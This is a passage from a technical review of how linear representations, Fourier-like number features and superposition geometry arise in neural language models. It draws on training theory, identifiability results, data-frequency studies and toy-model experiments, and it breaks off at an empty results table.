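If the embeddings stay fixed, gradient descent provably turns $\Delta$ towards the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. This direction depends on $w_1$ and $w_0$ but not on the word pair, so the vectors $\Delta$ for all pairs end up parallel.

Suppose $w_1=(1,0)$ and $w_0=(-1,0)$, with one pair starting at $\Delta=(0,1)$ and another at $(0,-1)$. After time $t$ they are at $(\ln(1+2t),\,1)$ and $(\ln(1+2t),\,-1)$. Their cosine starts at −1, reaches 0.8 after about 9.5 units of time and reaches 0.98 only after about 10,500. The second coordinates stay opposed, but the shared first coordinate keeps growing and eventually becomes much larger.

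The data determines which words are impossible, and the learner (softmax, cross-entropy and gradient descent) turns them into a common direction. The proof covers only contexts that fix a single concept, but in full training many other contexts also affect the same vectors.

Jiang and colleagues therefore ran simulations of the full problem. They generated random networks of three to seven concepts, drew each conditional probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and trained models to fill in randomly hidden concept values. The average cosine between difference vectors was 0.97 to nearly 1 for the unembeddings and 0.97 to 0.99 for the embeddings. The concepts usually depended on one another, so parallelism doesn't require independence. The result also held when some contexts were missing and when the models were trained with the Adam optimizer instead. But every concept was yes-or-no and every model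 used the same loss, so the simulations don't show whether the result holds for other kinds of concepts or other losses.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, varied both sides in a linear network trained with a squared loss. With two concepts, such as shape and colour, they split the representation into a part that depends on shape alone and an interaction, the part that makes the shape step differ between colours. If $\nu$ is the squared size of the interaction divided by that of the shape part, and the two parts are perpendicular, the cosine between the shape steps is

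$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

In the example with squares and circles, $\nu$ is 4 and the cosine is −0.6. In a network with one hidden layer, training ends with $\nu=\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}$, where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the ratios for the inputs and the targets. If the steps have a cosine of 0.6 in the inputs and 0.8 in the targets, their cosine in the hidden layer ends at 0.71. With six hidden layers and the same data, the cosine in the last hidden layer ends at 0.78. If the targets have no interaction, the cosine reaches 1 whatever the inputs are.

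With very small starting weights, the cosine can rise close to 1 during training and stay there for a long time, even if it eventually falls. With large starting weights, it doesn't rise above its final value. Small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes showed the predicted effects of depth and initialization. In this theory the size of the cosine depends on the data, the depth and the starting weights, so parallelism is jointly produced. The training experiments didn't include text, but when Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinear activation from one block of a trained language model, Gemma 4 E2B, the difference vectors became more parallel for all 18 translation concepts they tested.

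### What equally good models must share

As with word2vec's two sets of vectors, multiplying all embeddings by an invertible matrix, and all unembeddings by the inverse of its transpose, changes no prediction. Roeder, Metz and Kingma showed in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) that, under certain conditions, two models with identical predictions and the same number of dimensions can differ only by such a transformation. A concept that is a straight direction in one model is then a straight direction in the other. The main condition is that the embeddings span the whole space and that the differences between unembeddings do too.

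Such a transformation keeps parallel vectors parallel and linear probes working, but it can change every other angle. For example, stretching the first coordinate tenfold turns (1, 2) and (1, −2) into (10, 2) and (10, −2), which raises their cosine from −0.6 to 0.92. Predictions therefore determine whether the vectors are exactly parallel, but not how close to parallel they are otherwise, so an average cosine from a real model always depends partly on the learner.

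*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirements that the vectors span the space and that the models have the same number of dimensions. Without these requirements, parts of the representation may never affect a prediction, and equally good models can distort those parts in any way, even nonlinearly.

The models must share linearity in the parts of their representations that affect predictions. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a passage. If one model's embedding of the passage with the question is a linear function (plus a constant) of its embedding of the passage alone, the same holds for every model with identical predictions. A linear probe can then recover the answer from the embedding of the passage alone in all of them. Parallelism within the relevant parts must also carry over from one model to another, but the complete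 vectors need not be parallel.

Marconato and colleagues also give an exact test for parallelism within those parts. The difference vectors of two word pairs are parallel there if and only if some constant $\beta$, other than zero, satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}=\beta\,\ln\frac{p(\text{man}\mid x)}{p(\text{woman}\mid x)}$$

for every context $x$. This is a statement about probabilities, with no network in it. If real text satisfied it, every perfect softmax predictor would inherit parallel directions from the text. Contexts that make a word impossible are the awkward case, because the log ratio is then infinite and no softmax model can match it. In Jiang and colleagues' account, these are the contexts in which gradient descent produces the common direction.

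Real models show more parallelism than the theorem requires. Plots of principal components often show parallel difference vectors, even though large distortions in the unused parts, if there were any, would dominate such plots. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the vectors may span the space in practice, or that the architecture or training algorithm may keep the distortions small. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) also notes that Roeder and colleagues' result is limited to relating two learned representations to each other, and does not relate them to the hidden variables that generated the data.

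### How often a fact appears in the training text

Some relations are much more linear than others within the same model. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the reason in the training text. They used a test that Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2024. For a sentence such as "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the representation of the name in a middle layer and $o$ the final representation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The test approximates the computation by

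$$o\approx Ws+b,$$

with a single matrix $W$ and vector $b$ for the whole relation, calculated from the model's derivatives on eight examples. Its "faithfulness" score is the share of cases in which the formula gives the model's own answer. "Causality" is the share in which an edit to $s$, calculated from $W$, changes the answer to a chosen alternative, such as "guitar". This is a looser kind of linearity than parallelism, since $W$ can rotate and stretch the vectors.

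Merullo and colleagues tested 24 factual relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens of training text for some 10,000 names and terms. They counted how often each subject and its object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight checkpoints. They had no record of GPT-J's training batches, so for that model they counted co-occurrences within whole documents.

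The average number of subject-object co-occurrences correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Causality was typically above 0.9 once this average reached about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. It made little difference whether a relation passed the threshold early or late in training. Both OLMo models were trained on the Dolma corpus, so the fourfold gap between their thresholds suggests that the model affects the threshold. Model size is a plausible reason, but three models are too few to establish it.

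A model can also complete a relation accurately without representing it linearly. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality for this relation was only 44%. Stars and their constellations appeared together in the training data about 21 times on average.

These are correlations, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim, because retraining the models on altered text would have cost too much. Frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) examined one such difference in OLMo 3 7B. It used the prompt "… is known for" to estimate which words the model associates with a person, country or other entity before anyone asks about a particular relation. Across 28 relations, the rank of the model's answer among these associations had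 a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, compared with 0.46 for co-occurrence and 0.57 for the frequency of the object.

The two studies used different scores and different correlation coefficients, so the lower figure for co-occurrence doesn't refute the earlier one. Frequency could also act through these associations, if repeated mentions make the capital one of the first things the model associates with a country. But the co-occurrence count alone is not the best predictor in this newer model.

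### Trigger or explanation

Synthetic text allows a cleaner test of whether linearity requires differences in frequency. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with 2 to 16 relations and none of the frequency effects of real text. When training could change the subject vectors and they had enough dimensions, a linear map for each relation recovered the answers from them almost perfectly. When the subject vectors were frozen at random values, such maps did no better than chance, necessarily, because random vectors contain no facts. The frozen models still memorized all the facts, but for 16 relations they needed 512 dimensions instead of 128. Linear storage is therefore one of several ways to fit the same facts, and whether it appears depends on what training can adjust.

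Which things occur together can also matter, independently of how often each occurs. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes synthetic experiments from 2025 in which a linear "truth" direction emerged because true statements tended to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones.

Frequency is therefore a plausible trigger for linearity in real models, but it doesn't explain why the representations are linear. A model that sees France mentioned with Paris a thousand times could just as well store the pair in a lookup table. Linearity depends on how the odds between words vary across contexts, which is a property of the text, and on a learner that turns those odds into dot products. Even confirming that frequency is a trigger would require training the same model on corpora that differ only in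 how often they repeat the same facts. Ravfogel and colleagues' set-up would make this practical, but they didn't vary frequency.

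## Number representations: what text frequency gives and what the model adds

Many language models have a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. To such a model, 237 and 247 are unrelated symbols, and it can learn that both end in 7 only from how people use them. Even so, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported periodic patterns in the token embeddings of numbers, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. The strongest patterns repeat every 2, 2.5, 5 or 10 numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated two regularities that are easy to confuse and traced them to different sources.

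### Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10

The first regularity appears in the Fourier transform of the embeddings. If $e(n)$ is the embedding of the number $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, the power at frequency $\nu$ is

$$P(\nu)=\frac1N\left(\Big\|\sum_n e(n)\cos(2\pi\nu n)\Big\|^2+\Big\|\sum_n e(n)\sin(2\pi\nu n)\Big\|^2\right).$$

A pattern that repeats every $T$ numbers adds to the power at the frequency $\nu=1/T$ and its multiples. A spike is a frequency with much more power than the frequencies next to it.

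Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined, including transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models such as Mamba, and the classical word embeddings GloVe and FastText. The same spikes appear in a list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

They appear there because people favour round numbers. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) counted 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus for *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* and found that round numbers are more common than others of similar size. *On Round Numbers* (2010) reports a similar preference in Dutch, English, German and French, and relates roundness to the factors 10, 2 and 5. *The compositional nature of number concepts*, which used Google's collection of digitized books, reports that divisibility by 3 also makes a number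 more frequent.

To test whether frequency is enough to produce the spikes, Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers. Each number stayed as common as before but lost any connection to its context, and the spikes hardly changed.

This follows from the softmax formula in the previous section. If 50 is four times as common as 51 and the context doesn't indicate which is more likely, a good model has to satisfy $f(x)\cdot(g(50)-g(51))=\ln 4$ whenever a number comes next. These models use the same vectors for input and output tokens, so the embeddings must contain a direction along which numbers are ordered by their log frequency. Any periodicity in the log frequencies then appears in the embeddings.

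Frequency is therefore enough to produce the spikes, and in this sense they are inherited from it. The experiments did not test whether it is also necessary, because none of the changes to the text made all numbers equally common. The spikes might remain after that change, because context could also produce them.

### Why a spike is not enough

The second regularity is linear separability, meaning that a linear probe can read the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from the embedding. For $T=10$, the remainder is the last digit.

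Complete separation requires some power at period $T$. Fu and colleagues show that the power at the frequencies $1/T, 2/T, \dots, (T-1)/T$ adds up to $N$ times the variance among the average embeddings of the $T$ classes. If there is no such power, all the averages coincide, and no linear probe can separate the classes completely, as with the two pairs of points that shared a midpoint in the first section. (The theorem in the paper goes further and says that no linear probe can then beat chance, but this is too strong. If one class lies at 0 and the other is split equally between −1 and 1, a cut at 0.5 classifies three quarters of the points correctly.)

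The converse fails, as an example adapted from their proof shows. Write $n=r+10m$, where $r$ is the last digit, so that 237 has $r=7$ and $m=23$. Let the embedding be the single number

$$e(n)=Ar+Bm.$$

The class averages differ by $A$ from one digit to the next whatever $B$ is, so $A$ alone determines the power at period 10. With $A=1$ and $B=0.001$, all numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.099, and nine cuts separate the ten digits perfectly. With $B=6$, 237 and 241 both lie at 145. The power at period 10 is unchanged, still about 2.8 times that at neighbouring frequencies. But a linear classifier can make only nine cuts on the line, and with $B=6$ it gets at most 11% of the numbers right, compared with 10% for guessing.

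Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can search for a direction along which the classes differ but numbers within the same class don't. Whether such a direction exists depends on how the variation within classes is arranged, which the power spectrum doesn't show.

### Which parts of the text separability needs

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, and restricted what the models could learn from in various ways. They scored probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. For the last digit, a score of 85.4 means the probe is right about 87% of the time.

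| Training condition | Score for remainder mod 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| One number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Windows of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | about 0 |

The spikes were present in all eight conditions. Separability disappeared when the numbers were random, so frequency alone doesn't produce it.

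Co-occurrence with words and co-occurrence with other numbers both contribute, but neither alone brings the score close to the original. In the swapped text, each document received a run of consecutive numbers from elsewhere in the corpus. The numbers kept realistic neighbours among other numbers but no longer fitted the words around them, and the score fell to 28.8. In the condition with one number at a time, the model saw each number with its own surrounding words but never with another number. The score was 45.0, though part of the drop may come from the shorter passages.

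Only swapping and resampling changed the text. In the other conditions, the researchers limited which tokens could interact, which is strictly a change to the learner. But this has nearly the same effect as cutting the corpus into short passages, so it is reasonable to count it as a change to the data.

The scores also depend on the divisor. With the original text, the model scored 96.1 for remainders mod 2, 63.5 for mod 5 and 34.9 for mod 4, but was near chance for mod 3, 7 and 9. The mod 5 score is probably lower than the mod 10 score because each remainder mod 5 combines two last digits, such as 3 and 8, and a linear classifier has to cover the numbers ending in either digit with one region.

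All eight pretrained models in the study, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, scored above 98 for mod 2, 5 and 10, which fit the decimal pattern. Larger models also scored well on moduli that don't fit it. GPT-2 was at chance for mod 3, but Llama-3-8B scored 99.8, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 84.4 for mod 7 and 92.0 for mod 9. These models differ in training data as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two accounts for the higher scores.

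### The same text with different learners

The researchers kept the original text fixed and changed the architecture and the optimizer. AdamW is a standard optimizer, and Muon is a newer one for the weight matrices of hidden layers. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent architectures, while the LSTM dates from 1997.

| Learner | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
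| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not tested | near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | not tested | 39 |

Again, all of them had the spikes. Muon helped two architectures and slightly hurt the third, so neither optimizer is better in general. In the Muon runs, AdamW still trained the embeddings at the same learning rate as before, so the difference in the number embeddings must come through what the hidden layers learned.

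The LSTM is the clearest case of a spike without separability. It had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundred times smaller. Using 4 layers instead of 12 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 85 for mod 2 and 39 for mod 10. The original LSTM's failure therefore doesn't show that recurrent networks can't learn last digits, and Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too.

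Word2vec scored 29.3 on the same corpus, and vectors computed from pointwise mutual information, with negative values set to zero, scored 27.1. So simple co-occurrence counts contain some of the information, but the better language models extract much more from the same text. Separability depends on both the data and the model, because even the best learner in the study fails without informative contexts, and an LSTM without residual connections fails even when it has them.

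Separability may also help a model learn addition. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two of their transformers on addition, the one trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on text with resampled numbers. But resampling removes everything a model could learn about numbers from context, so the advantage may not come from separability.

### Training on sums instead of text

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems, which did not favor round numbers. With numbers of up to nine digits, the spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 still appeared and the probes for these remainders were nearly perfect, for both optimizers and both random seeds. The frequency of round numbers in the training data is therefore not the only possible source of the spikes.

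With numbers of up to three digits, the result depended on the optimizer and the seed. Training with Muon produced spikes at unrelated frequencies. One of the two AdamW runs suddenly began to solve new problems after a long period of memorization, and the other never did. The probes stayed near chance in every run.

The tokenizer explains much of this contrast. It cuts long numbers into groups of three digits, so the model has to add group by group. In 1,700 + 2,600, the last groups add up to 1,300, of which the model writes 300 and carries 1. Every output token is thus a sum mod 1,000, apart from the carry:

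$$c_i=(a_i+b_i+\text{carry})\bmod 1000.$$

Sums no larger than 999 fit in a single token and never wrap around, so the task doesn't require remainders. In a more direct test, the researchers kept six-digit addition and changed only the tokenizer. A tokenizer that splits numbers into groups of three digits produced the spikes and the separability, while one with single tokens for most six-digit numbers produced neither. But the second tokenizer needs about a thousand times as many number tokens, so each one appears far less often.

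The number base determines the periods. In base 10, models trained on six-digit addition separated remainders mod 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 they separated those mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues point to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a remainder mod 15 is equivalent to a pair of remainders mod 3 and mod 5. Since 16 is a power of 2, a remainder mod 16 can't be split this way. This can't be the full explanation, because whether a sum is even depends only on whether its two addends are, so parity would be just as useful in base 16 as in base 10.

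### Networks that learn modular addition

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, so in addition mod 113, 100 + 20 = 7. The full addition table contains every number equally often, so a model has no frequency pattern to inherit from it.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of this table and worked out how it computes the answer. The network first memorized its training examples and began to solve the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. By the end, it represented each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ for a few frequencies $w=2\pi k/113$, which places the numbers on circles. It combined two numbers through identities such as

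$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and gave each possible answer $c$ a score made up of terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. All these terms reach their maximum at the correct answer, and elsewhere they largely cancel.

Fu and colleagues cite Nanda and colleagues' work as an example of inferring modular structure from a Fourier spectrum, but Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Removing the main frequencies from its output made its performance worse than chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

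The main run used the frequencies $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A second seed gave 2, 9, 19 and 31, and a third gave 40, 44 and 53. Nothing in the full table makes one frequency better than another. Multiplying every number by 5 and taking remainders mod 113 shuffles the numbers but keeps every correct sum correct, so a solution at one frequency becomes an equally good solution at another.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the starting weights determine which frequency each hidden neuron learns. Random weights contain a little of every frequency. If the weights start small, the frequencies in each neuron grow independently. The one that starts out strongest, with its phases best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights, accelerates first and dominates the neuron. In a network with 512 neurons trained on addition mod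 23, each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together they covered all 11. A network this wide learns all the frequencies whatever the random seed, and the seed determines only which neuron learns which one.

A network's architecture determines how it uses its circles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two methods for addition mod 59. The "clock" method adds the two numbers' angles, as Nanda's network does, which requires multiplying coordinates. The "pizza" method finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle and works out which slice it lies in, which requires only absolute values. The pizza method has trouble with opposite points because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, this is true of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

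The researchers blended normal attention with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Networks with mostly normal attention learned the clock method and those with mostly constant attention learned the pizza method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more normal attention before they switched to the clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, architecture affects the details of the computation more than its general plan.

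Networks that learn the addition table don't always arrange the numbers in a circle. Among the one-layer networks that solved every validation problem, only 34% had embeddings that met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circles. With two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Nanda and colleagues also found that networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, didn't concentrate their embeddings on a few frequencies. Many solutions fit the addition table, and the architecture, training method and starting weights determine which one a network learns.

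### Is the tokenizer part of the data?

In some tokenizers, text frequency determines which numbers get their own token. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how byte pair encoding builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common pair of neighbouring pieces. GPT-3's vocabulary, built this way, has single tokens for nearly all multiples of 10 below 1,000 but lacks them for many other numbers. The tokenizer therefore favoured round numbers before the model's training began. GPT-2 has single tokens for only 819 of the thousand whole numbers below 1,000, so its high probe scores don't cover the rest.

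Other tokenizers split numbers by a rule that their designers chose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and the first two generations of Llama split them into single digits. With single digits, the last token of a number gives its remainder mod 10, so the model does not have to learn to compute it.

Singh and Strouse treat the tokenizer as an inductive bias. They gave GPT-3.5 addition problems such as 8302080 + 3529456. The tokenizer splits 8302080 from the left into 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas makes it split the number from the right into 8, 302 and 080, so that the groups in the two numbers and the answer line up. This raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well as commas, but extra tokens without the regrouping didn't help.

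But the tokenizer also defines what the model has to predict. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers on three-digit addition with separate tokenizers for the problem and the answer. The answer's tokenizer mattered more than the problem's. Networks that wrote the answer one digit at a time learned reliably, whether they read the problem as whole numbers or single digits, while those that had to produce the whole answer at once often failed. The internal representations also depended on the answer's tokenizer. Just before the answer, probes could recover all three of its digits from networks that wrote it as one token, but only the units digit from networks that wrote it digit by digit, starting with the units.

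These results favour treating the tokenized text, rather than the original characters, as the data. The training loss compares predictions with tokens, so changing the tokenizer changes the task. On this view, the remainders in long addition come from the training targets. If the data are the original digits, they look like a product of the learner, because the same sums produce remainders with one tokenizer but not another.

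Under either convention, comparing models with different tokenizers means varying the tokenizer as well as the architecture. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that 69% made such comparisons without reporting that the tokenizers differed. Fu and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by using only the Llama 3 tokenizer.

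## How correlated features share too few dimensions

The directions for last digits, months and places share a vector space with those for thousands of other features. Under superposition, this space has too few dimensions for all the directions to be perpendicular, so some must overlap. Nobody has a complete list of the features in a large language model, but in a small model the experimenter chooses them and can change their correlations while keeping the network the same.

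### Regular figures from independent features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained an autoencoder on artificial features. Each feature $f_i$ is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the rest. A matrix $W$ with one column $w_i$ per feature compresses the $d$ features into $m$ numbers, $h = Wf$, and the same matrix, transposed, turns them back into features:

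$$\hat f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\underbrace{\|w_i\|^2 f_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j}_{\text{interference}} + b_i\Big).$$

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, and the bias $b_i$ is a learned constant. Interference is the contribution from other active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$.

In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and their directions are +1 and −1. If only the first is active, then $h = 1$, and the second comes out as ReLU(−1) = 0, which is correct. The network makes a mistake only when both are active, since they cancel and both come out as 0. The expected squared error is therefore $2p^2$. A network that stores one feature perfectly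 and always outputs 0 for the other has an expected squared error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, the error is 0.005 for sharing the dimension and 0.05 for dropping a feature, but sharing is worse when $p$ is above 0.5.

Compression forces the features to overlap, and sparsity makes it rare for both to be active at once. When only one is active, the ReLU removes the interference on the other. Without the ReLU, no linear decoder can recover more than half of either feature's variance from this one number, however rare the features are. When Elhage and colleagues left out the ReLU, their autoencoder kept the $m$ most important features and dropped the others.

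With the ReLU, the result depended on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, as two antipodal pairs (vectors pointing in opposite directions). At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

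The loss shows where the pentagon comes from. If feature $i$ has the value 1 and all others are 0, its interference adds

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

to the error when all features are equally important. Negative overlaps cost nothing here. For five vectors of length 1 in a plane, the squared overlaps always add up to at least 7.5, counting each pair in both directions. A regular pentagon reaches this minimum, but so do two perpendicular vectors combined with three at 120 degrees to each other, so a linear decoder gives no reason to prefer either. Positive overlaps account for only 0.95 of the pentagon's total. In the other arrangement they account for more than twice as much, however one turns the three vectors. A slight negative bias removes some of the small positive interference that remains, and slightly longer vectors make up for what the bias takes from the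 signal.

In a larger model, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed many small figures at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupies. For vectors of equal length, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared cosines between the feature's direction and every direction, including its own. Each member of an antipodal pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each corner of a triangle gets 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The values clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (antipodal pairs), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms). Several of these figures also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere.

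Independent features that are equally common have a covariance matrix that is the same in every direction, so the pentagons and tetrahedra do not come from correlations in the data. The shapes also depend on the model. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping features, where the ReLU model forms small shapes. Relative to the correlations in the data, then, learning creates the shapes. But sparsity is also a statistic of the data, and it determines whether the shapes appear at all. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model.

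### When interference helps

Features in real text are correlated, which changes the effect of overlap between their representations. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which a model makes concepts overlap because they are related.

Suppose two features always have the same value $f$, and the network has one dimension to represent both. If both directions are $1/\sqrt2$, each feature's signal is $f/2$ and the interference from the other feature is also $f/2$. These add up to exactly $f$, the correct value, so no ReLU is needed to remove the interference.

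Elhage and colleagues saw a partial version of this with six features in two dimensions. The features came in three pairs, and the two features in each pair were always active together but with unrelated values. When the features were rare, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair merged into a single direction, its principal component. When the networks had more dimensions, they placed correlated features at right angles instead.

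Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, worked out the general case. Suppose the data, after subtracting the average, vary in only $m$ directions, and $W^\top W$ is the projection onto those directions. The projection leaves every data point unchanged, so the reconstruction is perfect and the interference on feature $i$ must equal

$$(1-\|w_i\|^2)\,f_i.$$

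The interference is proportional to the signal. For example, if twelve features vary along a perfect circle, each $w_i$ has a squared length of 1/6, and the other eleven features supply five sixths of every reconstruction. Real data also vary in other directions, which adds error to the interference.

The two solutions require weights of different size. A projection onto $m$ dimensions has $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature vectors, and they add up to the sum of the eigenvalues, so

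$$\sum_i\|w_i\|^2 = m.$$

Filtering interference with a ReLU requires a squared length of about 1 for every feature kept, because each feature has to produce its own signal. For twelve features in two dimensions, the squared lengths add up to about 12, compared with 2 for the projection, which copies the data's main components. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, acts much like a penalty on this sum, so it favours the projection. A tight bottleneck also favours the projection, but only if a few components describe most of the data.

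### Words in Wikipedia

Prieto and colleagues tested this with the same kind of autoencoder and real text. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has a 1 for each of these words that occurs there and a 0 for each that doesn't. The features are therefore known exactly, and their correlations come from the text.

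The network arranged words by how often they occur together. Months formed a circle, as they do in word embeddings, and seasonal words such as "Christmas" pointed towards the months they accompany. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it as about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" supplied much of the remaining value when they were also in the input.

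The word "Beatles" depended on its context even more. The network hardly reconstructed it when it appeared alone. In real passages the network recovered more than half of its variance, and interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the held-out passages that contained the word. The ReLU was still needed because passages about pop music don't always mention the Beatles. With a negative bias, it kept the output at zero when the word was likely from context but missing.

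Helpful and filtered interference thus occur in the same network, and even for the same word. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered at least half the variance for only the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words needed the ReLU to reach that level. Even words that the networks reconstructed badly lay near related words, so being near related words on a map of word vectors doesn't show that the network has stored a word accurately.

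### The same data with different bottlenecks

In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the number of dimensions. Each artificial document had a hidden date, and each of twelve "month" features was more likely to be active the closer its month was to that date. The correlations in the data therefore formed a circle regardless of what the network learned.

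| Dimensions | Linear autoencoder | ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | Circular pattern | Circular pattern |
| 6 to 10 | Circular pattern | Antipodal pairs |
| 12 | No compression | All features perpendicular, no circle |

Six dimensions are just enough to give each of six antipodal pairs of months its own line. With six or more, the ReLU network filtered out interference instead of using it. A pair causes errors only when both months are active, so pairing months that seldom occur together causes the fewest errors. Elhage and colleagues had found that their networks tended to give such features opposite directions. The pairing may therefore still carry some information about the calendar, although the order of neighbouring months is lost. With twelve dimensions, no features have to overlap, and the weights contain no information about the correlations.

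The circle is a clear case of selection as defined in the second section. It was in the data throughout, and the size of the bottleneck determined whether it also appeared in the weights.

The Wikipedia model behaved similarly, but groups of words changed at different numbers of dimensions. As the number grew, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another while the Roman numerals from I to X, which are rarer, were still in order. Clusters of related words, such as sports terms or names, were distinct at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but weight decay restored them. Prieto and colleagues judged the clusters by eye from two-dimensional maps, though three mapping methods gave similar pictures.

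Weight decay can also create a bottleneck where the architecture has none. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers whose representations had 384 dimensions. As they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2, the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6. A layer's width is therefore a poor guide to how much its features have to share dimensions.

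### Agreement between runs

If the data determine an arrangement, networks with different random starting weights should all find it. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier, a linear network with a narrow middle layer. Each input holds pieces of evidence for several classes, and the network has to name the class with the most evidence. The experimenters compared three kinds of data:

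- Uncorrelated: every piece of evidence appears independently.
- Paired: evidence for one class always appears together with evidence for a partner class.
- Globally correlated: the classes lie on a ring, and evidence for neighbouring classes tends to appear together.

They trained ten networks on each kind and computed the cosines between all class vectors in each network. They then correlated these cosines for all 45 pairs of networks, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

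| Classes and dimensions | Uncorrelated | Paired | Globally correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
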